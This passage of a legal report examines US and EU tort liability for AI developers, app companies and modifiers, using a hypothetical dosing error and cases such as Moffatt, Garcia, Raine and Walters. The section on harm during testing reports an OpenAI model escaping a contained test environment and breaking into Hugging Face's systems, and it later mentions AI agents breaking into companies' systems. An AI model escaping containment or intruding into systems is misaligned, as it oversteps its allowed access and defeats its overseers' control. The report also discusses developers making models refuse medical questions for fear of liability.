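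Such figures are rarely available in real cases. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Axios notes that norms of reasonable safety practice in AI are still emerging, which makes it harder for a patient to show that a company fell short of them.

### Causation

The patient has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. If the developer carelessly skipped its tests on children's doses but the patient is an adult, the missing tests had nothing to do with the injury. If the patient is a child, the court must still decide whether the tests would have revealed the fault and whether the developer would then have corrected it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that this requirement will often protect developers, because nobody can trace causes through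 such an opaque system.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of good claims. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume the user would have heeded a warning. A patient might ask for a similar presumption if the developer had left a known dosing fault off the model card.

One of his precedents, *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), also concerned a wrong dose. A naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the recommended maximum of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that prescribing an overdose is careless because it raises the risk of such harm, and that when the harm follows, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. Developers test the doses their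 models recommend to prevent overdoses, so a patient who overdoses on an untested model's advice could make the same argument.

The argument against the developer is weaker in the open version, because the modifier changed the weights before the patient asked the question. If the original model answers that question correctly, more testing of it would not have revealed the error, and the claim against the developer probably fails. The claim against the app company is simpler, since a filter would have stopped the excessive dose whichever company had introduced the error. More than one careless company can cause the same injury, so the app company's fault does not automatically excuse the others.

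### Damage

Negligence law most readily compensates damage such as a hospital stay. If the patient had noticed the mistake and suffered only anxiety, a US court would probably reject the claim. The duty to avoid causing emotional distress or purely financial loss applies only in narrow circumstances. An applicant in the hiring case mainly loses wages, so she would normally turn to discrimination law.

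Ramakrishnan worries that this leaves some victims without a remedy. If a careless developer's AI sales agent cheated a customer out of money, the customer might have no negligence claim against the developer. He proposes a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to prevent distress, which might let users sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to.

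### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A business can be liable in negligence for purely financial loss when it misinforms its own customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this principle to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and Air Canada later refused a partial refund.

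The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

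The app company in the dosage case could expect a similar response if it blamed its model, whether the weights were open or closed. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision did not depend on who had built it. California has since passed a law that bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

The tribunal cited no evidence about how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. It inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it, which made the claim much easier to win. However, a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced. Moffatt also sued only the airline, so the case offers little guidance on when a patient could recover damages from the model's developer.

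### Publishing "as is"

Software licences commonly offer a program "as is", without any promise that it works. An open-weight developer might use such a licence and then argue that it is not responsible for what happened later. The licence may limit claims by the modifier or the app company that accepted it, but the patient never agreed to it, so the developer needs other defences against the patient's claim.

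A developer could argue that someone else's later misuse of its model caused the harm. This defence is strongest when the misuse was unusual or the developer had no reason to expect it. It is weaker if the release was careless because misuse was likely. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised that someone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against theft and criminal misuse. A developer whose tests had shown that its model could help people make a biological weapon would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to expect such misuse.

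Loss of control explains why the developer did not correct the copy that caused the injury, but it does not excuse a careless release. In the worked example, the developer owed more care before release because it would lose control afterwards. The difficulty of tracing the weights is a more dependable defence, since it can let even a careless developer escape liability.

### Gifts of food and code

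Developers of free software have rarely had to pay for harm caused by their code. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes this partly to a tradition of not penalising volunteers, reinforced by licence terms, and partly to the difficulty of suing scattered and sometimes anonymous contributors. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that this immunity, which many people assume also covers open AI models, rests on a discredited theory of charitable immunity. US courts used to protect charities, including hospitals, from many negligence suits, but most states have abolished or restricted that protection. Choi accepts that giving away a model can be generous and useful, but thinks the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply.

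Choi compares free code to donated food and blood. Under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, a person who gives away tainted food can be liable even though it was a gift. Legislatures have since given donors limited protection. A 1996 US law, for example, shields people who donate apparently wholesome food to charities in good faith, unless they were grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. A legislature could give open-weight developers similar protection, which would excuse an ordinary oversight but not publishing a model despite knowing that it makes serious dosing errors.

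The analogy works best when the fault is already in the original weights. If the modifier's medical dialogues introduced the wrong dose, the developer is more like someone who donated sound food that a kitchen later spoiled. Choi also thinks it is impractical to make commercial users inspect all the free code they rely on. That objection has some force for weights, which nobody can read line by line, but the app company can still test its own product and install a filter.

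### The case for protecting open developers

Supporters of open models fear that liability would stop developers from publishing them. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes this case and argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than the building of general-purpose tools. On this view, developers who had to pay for what strangers do with a model would restrict its uses, and fewer would publish their weights. Only large companies could survive the lawsuits, so startups would fail and leave the market to a few incumbents selling cautious products.

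a16z would therefore presume that users are liable for outputs they prompted, unless responsibility clearly lies with the developer. It also suggests caps on damages and a time limit for claims, and wants each defendant to pay only for its own share of the fault. On damages of $1 million, a developer that was 10% at fault would pay $100,000, even if the app company had gone bankrupt and could not pay its share. Kevin Frazier, whose views Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, disputes, adds that different rules in each state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

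The firm invests in such startups, but the worry about lost benefits is reasonable, and the Hand formula counts that loss as part of the burden of precaution. The presumption fits a criminal who prompts a model to write malware much better than a patient who asks an innocent question about a medicine. The guide accepts that medicine may need special liability rules. Ramakrishnan agrees that courts may have to limit developers' duties in order to preserve the benefits of AI, but considers it indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse they could foresee.

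### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil would make it much easier to recover damages from developers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger. US law calls such activities abnormally dangerous and makes the people who engage in them pay for the injuries that result, even if they were careful. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main weaknesses in current law: victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to obtain.

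Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because it would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, though they receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society. One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses. Suppose frank answers prevent 100 injuries for each one they cause. A developer that must pay for the one injury, and earns little from preventing the others, may make the model refuse to answer. Under negligence, the developer pays only if letting the model answer was unreasonable.

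In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes grants, tax credits and prizes to reward AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not help here, because the developer could collect it and still have its model refuse risky questions. He argues that only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would solve the problem, and he doubts that any government could run one.

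They also disagree about dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. Weil argues that a court cannot find a developer negligent unless it can identify a reasonable precaution the developer missed. Ramakrishnan responds that releasing the model can itself be the careless act, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. The Hand formula supports Ramakrishnan, since holding a model back is also a precaution. But if the model's benefits outweigh its risks, releasing it is reasonable under the formula, and a patient injured by an unpredictable fault gets no compensation, whereas under strict liability the developer would have to pay.

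US courts seem unlikely to adopt Weil's rule without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. Courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it has become common. Even a court that accepted the comparison with dynamite might apply strict liability only to abilities such as designing pathogens, so the patient in the dosage case would still have to prove carelessness.

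### Proof from a malfunction

That proof can be expensive. Ramakrishnan points out that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many specialists used to work for the leading developers, may own shares in them, or may need their cooperation. He proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a patient shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

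Courts already reason like this about some accidents. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court might infer fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan suggests several tests for a malfunction, such as whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety or did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. He distinguishes a chatbot that invents plainly false medical information from one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Recommending a tenfold overdose would probably count as a malfunction, but recommending a dose on which competent doctors might disagree would not.

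One objection is that patients would have less reason to investigate what companies did. Negligence suits can reveal damaging facts, and families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Ramakrishnan expects patients to keep looking for such evidence because it can increase their damages. He also thinks it unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation mainly for the public's benefit.

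The rule is harder to apply to the open version of the dosage case. A bizarre answer suggests that someone was careless, but the careless party could have been the developer, the modifier or the app company. Comparing the original model's answer with the modified copy's could show whether the developer or the modifier should have to explain the bizarre answer.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters it less when the possible harm exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows what each would cost the developer under strict liability if it had to surrender all its assets after a disaster.

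| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but averts a further $800 million in expected losses. Under strict liability, though, a self-interested developer would choose the basic programme because it minimises the developer's own total cost.

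Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, since a careful developer may escape liability. This is only partly true in this example. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it rather than face a total cost of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan recognises that no form of liability gives developers enough reason to prevent harm on this scale, which further supports the regulation he favours.

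Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes compulsory liability insurance for advanced AI and paying part of any punitive damages into a safety fund. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents, when the developer could still pay, if the most cost-effective ways of preventing those accidents would also have reduced the risk of an uninsurable disaster. Weil sees a danger that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about the larger risk.

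A modifier can run out of money much sooner. If a volunteer with $20,000 in savings caused the overdose, even a modest hospital bill could exceed what the patient can recover from the volunteer, which would give the patient a strong reason to sue the developer or the app company instead.

### Harm during testing

A developer can cause harm before it has sold or published anything. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, it exploited several previously unknown software flaws to obtain secret information. Product liability generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product, so it would not cover such an incident. Negligence can apply to internal tests, stolen weights and models that a developer gives away without a commercial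 motive, and Ramakrishnan considers this a major advantage.

Causation would be fairly easy to prove here, because OpenAI was running the model itself and announced what had happened. A court could assess breach by comparing the cost of better containment with the risk to outsiders. Damage is harder to establish. One commenter on the forum post thought Hugging Face had not suffered enough harm to sue, while another suggested it could claim the cost of investigating and cleaning up after the break-in.

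Ramakrishnan's analysis of a similar hypothetical case supports the first commenter. He finds that if a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, existing tort law does not compensate the company for the cost of investigating. To award compensation, a court would have to create a new duty, perhaps borrowing from the federal law against computer hacking. Public authorities may have other options. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which Axios interprets as a sign that they may investigate under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

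At the testing stage, a developer's plans to publish the weights make no difference, since it still controls the only copies. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever deploys a model liable, without proof of carelessness. OpenAI would be liable for the break-in, Google for an open model that it ran on its own hardware, and a private person for one run at home. A commenter objected that developers would then have an enormous incentive to publish their riskiest models and pass the liability to others. The post's author replied that businesses might prefer to pay for a closed model and let its developer bear the risk. Negligence gives developers less opportunity to pass on liability this way, because they can still be liable for publishing a model carelessly.

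## United States law: products, speech and platform immunity

When people sue over a chatbot's answers in the United States, the company often asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start, on grounds unrelated to how careful it was. A patient with good evidence of carelessness can therefore lose before a jury hears any of it. The company may argue that a chatbot is not a product, that the First Amendment protects the answers as speech, or that it is immune under Section 230, a 1996 law protecting platforms that carry other people's content. The first argument defeats only product liability claims, so the patient could still sue for negligence, but either of the others could end the whole case.

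A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy, so a plaintiff who gets past this stage has not yet proved them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to AI characters, many of them based on celebrities or fiction. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. Her complaint says he became addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with that character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a language model.

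In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Garcia objected to both what the characters wrote and how the app was designed. She alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She treated the app as a product for claims about those defects, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app". She also said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech.

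The judge's decision about Google matters more to companies that supply models to others. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, helped integrate it into the app and provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. The judge allowed Garcia to argue that Google had made a component of a defective product. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, because Google employees had allegedly warned that users might read too much into a model's words.

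The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which reported that the terms were not immediately available. No court decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that no appeal court reviewed the ruling either. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

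### Is a model a product?

A product liability claimant must show that a product was defective. US courts recognise three kinds of defect: a fault in making a particular copy, an unsafe design, and an inadequate warning. Ramakrishnan notes that claims about design and warnings often come close to negligence, despite the law's reputation for being strict. One common test weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. A health app with no filter for excessive doses could fail this test for much the same reason it would fail the Hand formula. However, product liability can apply to every business in the chain of distribution, including a seller that was not careless.

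The best argument for calling a model a product rests on the purpose of product liability law. A driver cannot inspect a car's accelerator, so courts place the cost of a defect on the manufacturer, which is better able to prevent it and insure against it. A patient cannot inspect a model's weights either. Courts have already applied product liability law to some software. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a case about whether the app had distracted a driver who hit someone. A Missouri appeal court reached the same conclusion about a ride-hailing app in 2025.

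*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* supports the other side. As Tone (2026) recounts in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* in 1988, ate what they had picked, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the printed book might be a product but its ideas were not. The readers could have sued under product liability if a defect in the physical book had injured them. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks a chatbot's answers belong with the ideas. Courts applied similar reasoning to Dungeons & Dragons and to video games that families blamed for violence.

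Judge Conway tried to respect this distinction by separating the app's design from its content. The post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog calls the line illusory, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. A court took a similar view in a suit against Netflix by the family of a girl who died by suicide. The family blamed the company's recommendation algorithm for showing her a series about a teenager's suicide, and the court replied that there would be no claim without the content.

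The dosage case falls close to this line. A wrong dose resembles a wrong entry in the mushroom book, so the patient would do better to argue that the app had no filter and never asked for the patient's age. *Winter* also helps the patient a little, because the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An app that calculates a dose from a patient's weight is more like a chart than a general chatbot is.

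California courts may give less weight to whether something counts as a product. In 2023 a state judge there held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue.

### Is the output protected speech?

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a model's output deserves protection because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. Tone adds that an AI developer, unlike a newspaper, cannot check each sentence before releasing it, so a developer that feared lawsuits might stop its model from discussing whole subjects, such as medicines.

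Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she doubted that Character.AI's output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court. Barrett reasoned that when a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular view, the algorithm carries out the company's own choice of message, but it is less clear that any person has made that choice if the company asks a language model to remove whatever is "hateful". Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second example.

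This is a weak basis for denying protection, because Justice Barrett was raising a question in a separate opinion that did not bind other courts. Eric Goldman's blog also calls it plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech, and suggests that the companies weakened their case by relying on listeners' rights instead of their own right to publish. Another court could easily reach a different result.

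However, protected speech can still lead to liability. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks AI output is probably protected, subject to the usual exceptions, such as defamation. He explains in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the First Amendment generally prevents negligence claims over opinions, fiction and true statements, but permits some claims over false statements of fact. For example, saying that a drug's maximum dose is 400 milligrams when it is 40 is a false statement of fact.

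The patient would still have to overcome the second half of *Winter*, in which the court refused to make a publisher check the facts in its books. Tone accepts that a speaker is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has a special relationship with the listener, as a psychiatrist has with a patient. That helps a claim against an app that presents itself as a medical adviser more than a claim against the developer of a general model. Tone also accepts that ordinary tort law applies when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, because the harm doesn't come from anyone reading the agent's words.

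Publishing the weights weakens the developer's free-speech claim to editorial control, because the modifier's medical dialogues also shaped the answer, but it does not change the patient's right to receive information. The developer might instead argue that the weights themselves are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This argument is harder to make for weights, which nobody can read the way programmers read code.

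### Section 230

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a member of a health forum recommends a dangerous dose, a patient who follows the advice generally cannot sue the forum's owner for carrying the post. To receive the same protection, an AI company would have to show that someone else provided the information in its model's answer.

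The argument for immunity is that a model's answers draw on text other people wrote and respond to a request the user typed. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson suggests that a developer could keep a plausible claim to immunity by building answers from extracts of other sources, as Google does in its search results. A health app that quoted a hospital leaflet word for word would have a fairly strong defence if the leaflet were wrong.

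A developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity when its model composes its own sentence about a dose, because the statute denies immunity to anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. Henderson recalls that Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a case about YouTube, indicated that Section 230 would probably not cover generative AI. He also points out that developers who want immunity have a reason to do less safety training, because the more they train a model to give the answers they prefer, the harder it is to attribute those answers to others.

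The main cases have not settled whether Section 230 protects chatbots. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court in *Garcia* did not address the statute, although treating the app as a product could weaken later claims to immunity. Trials over social media addiction suggest how a judge might proceed. In one described in Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, the judge separated content from product design and told the jury not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects.

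In the open version of the dosage case, the host may have the best claim to immunity. A site that only stores weights for download carries a file someone else made, much as a forum carries posts. If the host also runs the model for customers, its claim is less convincing because its computers help produce new text.

### Raine and the other suits against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His family sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI replied that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT was to blame (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's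 Suicide*, 2025).

Ramakrishnan has found no case of this kind in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead said they took reasonable precautions, so they have not relied on Matthias's responsibility gap.

Other families and users then sued OpenAI too. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 suits, including *Raine*, as the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight suits described in the request to group them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The judge paused all 12 until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). There appears to have been no ruling since on whether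 ChatGPT is a product or whether its answers are speech.

A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT fed his delusions about conspiracies against him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because a similar one was under way in state court. Courthouse News reports that the judge found he was allowed to do so but not required to, and accused OpenAI of misstating the law. His ruling concerned which court should proceed and did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

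A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University concerns what a company must do about a dangerous user. The widow of a man killed in the attack alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No decision on OpenAI's request had been reported by early December 2026.

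The closest real parallel to the dosage case is a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes his claim that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His suit could test whether *Winter* protects a chatbot that gives a sick person individual advice. Because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the service, he does not have to work out which of several companies introduced the error.

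State governments have sued too. In June 2026, Florida alleged that ChatGPT is a dangerous product. Texas sued under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Such laws generally cover services as well as goods, so Texas may avoid the dispute over what counts as a product. Tone cites a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026.

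### Walters v. OpenAI

One plaintiff has taken a claim over a false AI answer to judgment, and he lost. In May 2023, according to AEI, AmmoLand.com editor Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's legal complaint. ChatGPT invented an account in which the radio host Mark Walters was an embezzler, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. *The Listener's First Amendment* lists her three grounds: the statement had no defamatory meaning, Walters had shown neither negligence nor the more serious fault that public figures must prove, and he could not recover damages. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, she emphasised OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the user's obligation to check its answers.

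A health app could hardly count on the same result as in *Walters*. Its business depends on patients trusting its answers, and a general warning about mistakes does not help a patient spot a wrong dose. The tribunal in *Moffatt* took the opposite approach, holding that an airline's customers did not have to check its chatbot's answers elsewhere. But the developer of a general model might well benefit from *Walters*, particularly if it had told businesses not to rely on the model for medicine.

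| Case | Main allegation | What a court has decided | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | The design of Character.AI led to a boy's death | Most claims could go ahead | Settled, January 2026 |
| *Raine* and the suits joined with it | ChatGPT contributed to suicides and other harm | One court should manage the 12 suits together | Paused until a trial judge took over, February 2026 |
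| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan his attack | No reported ruling | Both sides have argued over dismissal, October 2026 |
| *Walters* | ChatGPT falsely described a man as an embezzler | OpenAI was not liable | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |

### Free weights and commercial distribution

Even if courts agree that models are products, a developer that gives its weights away may not be subject to product liability. The law applies to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. Someone who sells an old toaster to a neighbour is not in that business, and neither is a university that publishes a model purely for research. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability almost certainly doesn't cover a release without a commercial motive. The patient could then sue the developer only for negligence.

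A free release can still be commercial. An influential summary of US product liability law covers businesses that hand out products to promote their use or some other commercial activity, as a food company does with free samples. A company that rents out computers might publish a model because people who download it will need computers to run it on. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability would arguably apply to such a release, though this is not entirely clear. The patient would need evidence of the developer's motives, such as internal emails or presentations to investors, and many developers have mixed motives.

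Courts could avoid this inquiry by treating every release as a distribution, but Ramakrishnan warns that this would expose hobbyists to liability. He imagines a developer that publishes a model without any commercial motive. The model is defective because it tells clearly suicidal users where to find tall buildings nearby. A hobbyist downloads it, builds it into an application and puts the application online for anyone to use. It may be reasonable to hold the developer liable for the resulting injuries, but it seems much less reasonable to hold the hobbyist liable. Yet product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so if the developer's free release counts as a distribution, the hobbyist's does too.

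Courts have given three main reasons for holding everyone in a distribution chain liable. A distributor may be able to make the product safer or pressure the manufacturer, it may be the only party the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost of injuries across the chain. The hobbyist has no influence over the developer and no sales to spread the cost across. Only the second reason might apply, for example if the developer were abroad and beyond the court's reach. Judges could make an exception for hobbyists, but Ramakrishnan expects each such exception to make the law less predictable.

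The patient in the open dosage case would still have a commercial defendant in the app company, which distributes its app as a business even if it paid nothing for the model. The company could not escape product liability merely by showing that the fault was already in the weights. A volunteer who modified the model would probably not face product liability but could still be liable for negligence.

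The claims against Google in *Garcia* suggest another way to hold a model's developer liable. A post on Eric Goldman's blog warns that the ruling could make any company strictly liable if others build on its model, and that developers would respond by offering only finished services. That probably overstates the risk for open-weight developers. A component supplier is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had helped with the integration. An open-weight developer that has never heard of the app company has given no such help, but it could still be liable for a defect in the original weights if it released them commercially.

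### No known ruling against an open-weight developer

No US court appears to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for what other people did with it. *Garcia*, *Walters*, the coordinated suits and the Florida cases all concern services that a company ran itself, so the existing rulings offer little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a developer and others who modify its model.

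Several of the design faults alleged in *Garcia*, such as the missing age checks, belonged to the app. In an open-weight case, the same reasoning would apply first to the deployer. The suits against OpenAI also rely on its continuing contact with users, whose conversations it could have monitored or stopped. If OpenAI can plausibly say that it did not know what a ChatGPT user was planning, the developer of a downloaded model can say so more convincingly. Henderson adds that the developer could blame whoever fine-tuned the model to get around its safeguards.

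None of this makes open-weight developers immune. A plaintiff could still argue that releasing the model was itself negligent, a claim the chatbot cases have not tested. The lack of rulings may also reflect how hard it is to trace a downloaded model, or how little money many people who modify models have. Settlements like the one in *Garcia* prevent appeals courts from clarifying the law, so an open-weight developer may wait years to learn what it is liable for.

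### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims under federal law. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as its developer. That would probably include an app company that fine-tuned downloaded weights on its own medical dialogues. The original developer would have good reason to argue that the fine-tuning, rather than its original weights, caused the wrong dose.

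Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would instead give developers immunity when professionals such as doctors use their models to serve clients, provided the developers publish documentation about the models. The immunity would not apply when a patient uses a health app without a doctor. An earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, which lapsed, would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving the "use or provision" of generative AI. "Provision" might have covered a host that only stored open weights for download.

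Pressure for legislation grew after AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

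A law that made developers pay for all misuse would be hardest on those that publish weights, because they cannot cut off a criminal who has a copy. Lawmakers could excuse developers that monitor their customers and suspend the dangerous ones, but an open-weight developer could not use that defence for downloaded copies. Such a developer would need a defence based on what it did before release, such as testing the model, filtering its training data or publishing it in stages.

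## The European Union's product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products, including software, so the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive largely settles whether AI systems count as products, whereas in the United States an injured person may first have to persuade a judge that they do. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026.

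A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states have to pass by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another 12 states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). But Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

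In a country that misses the deadline, an injured patient will generally have to sue under the older national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Judges there must still interpret national law to fit the Directive as far as the wording of the national law allows.

### Software, damage and defects

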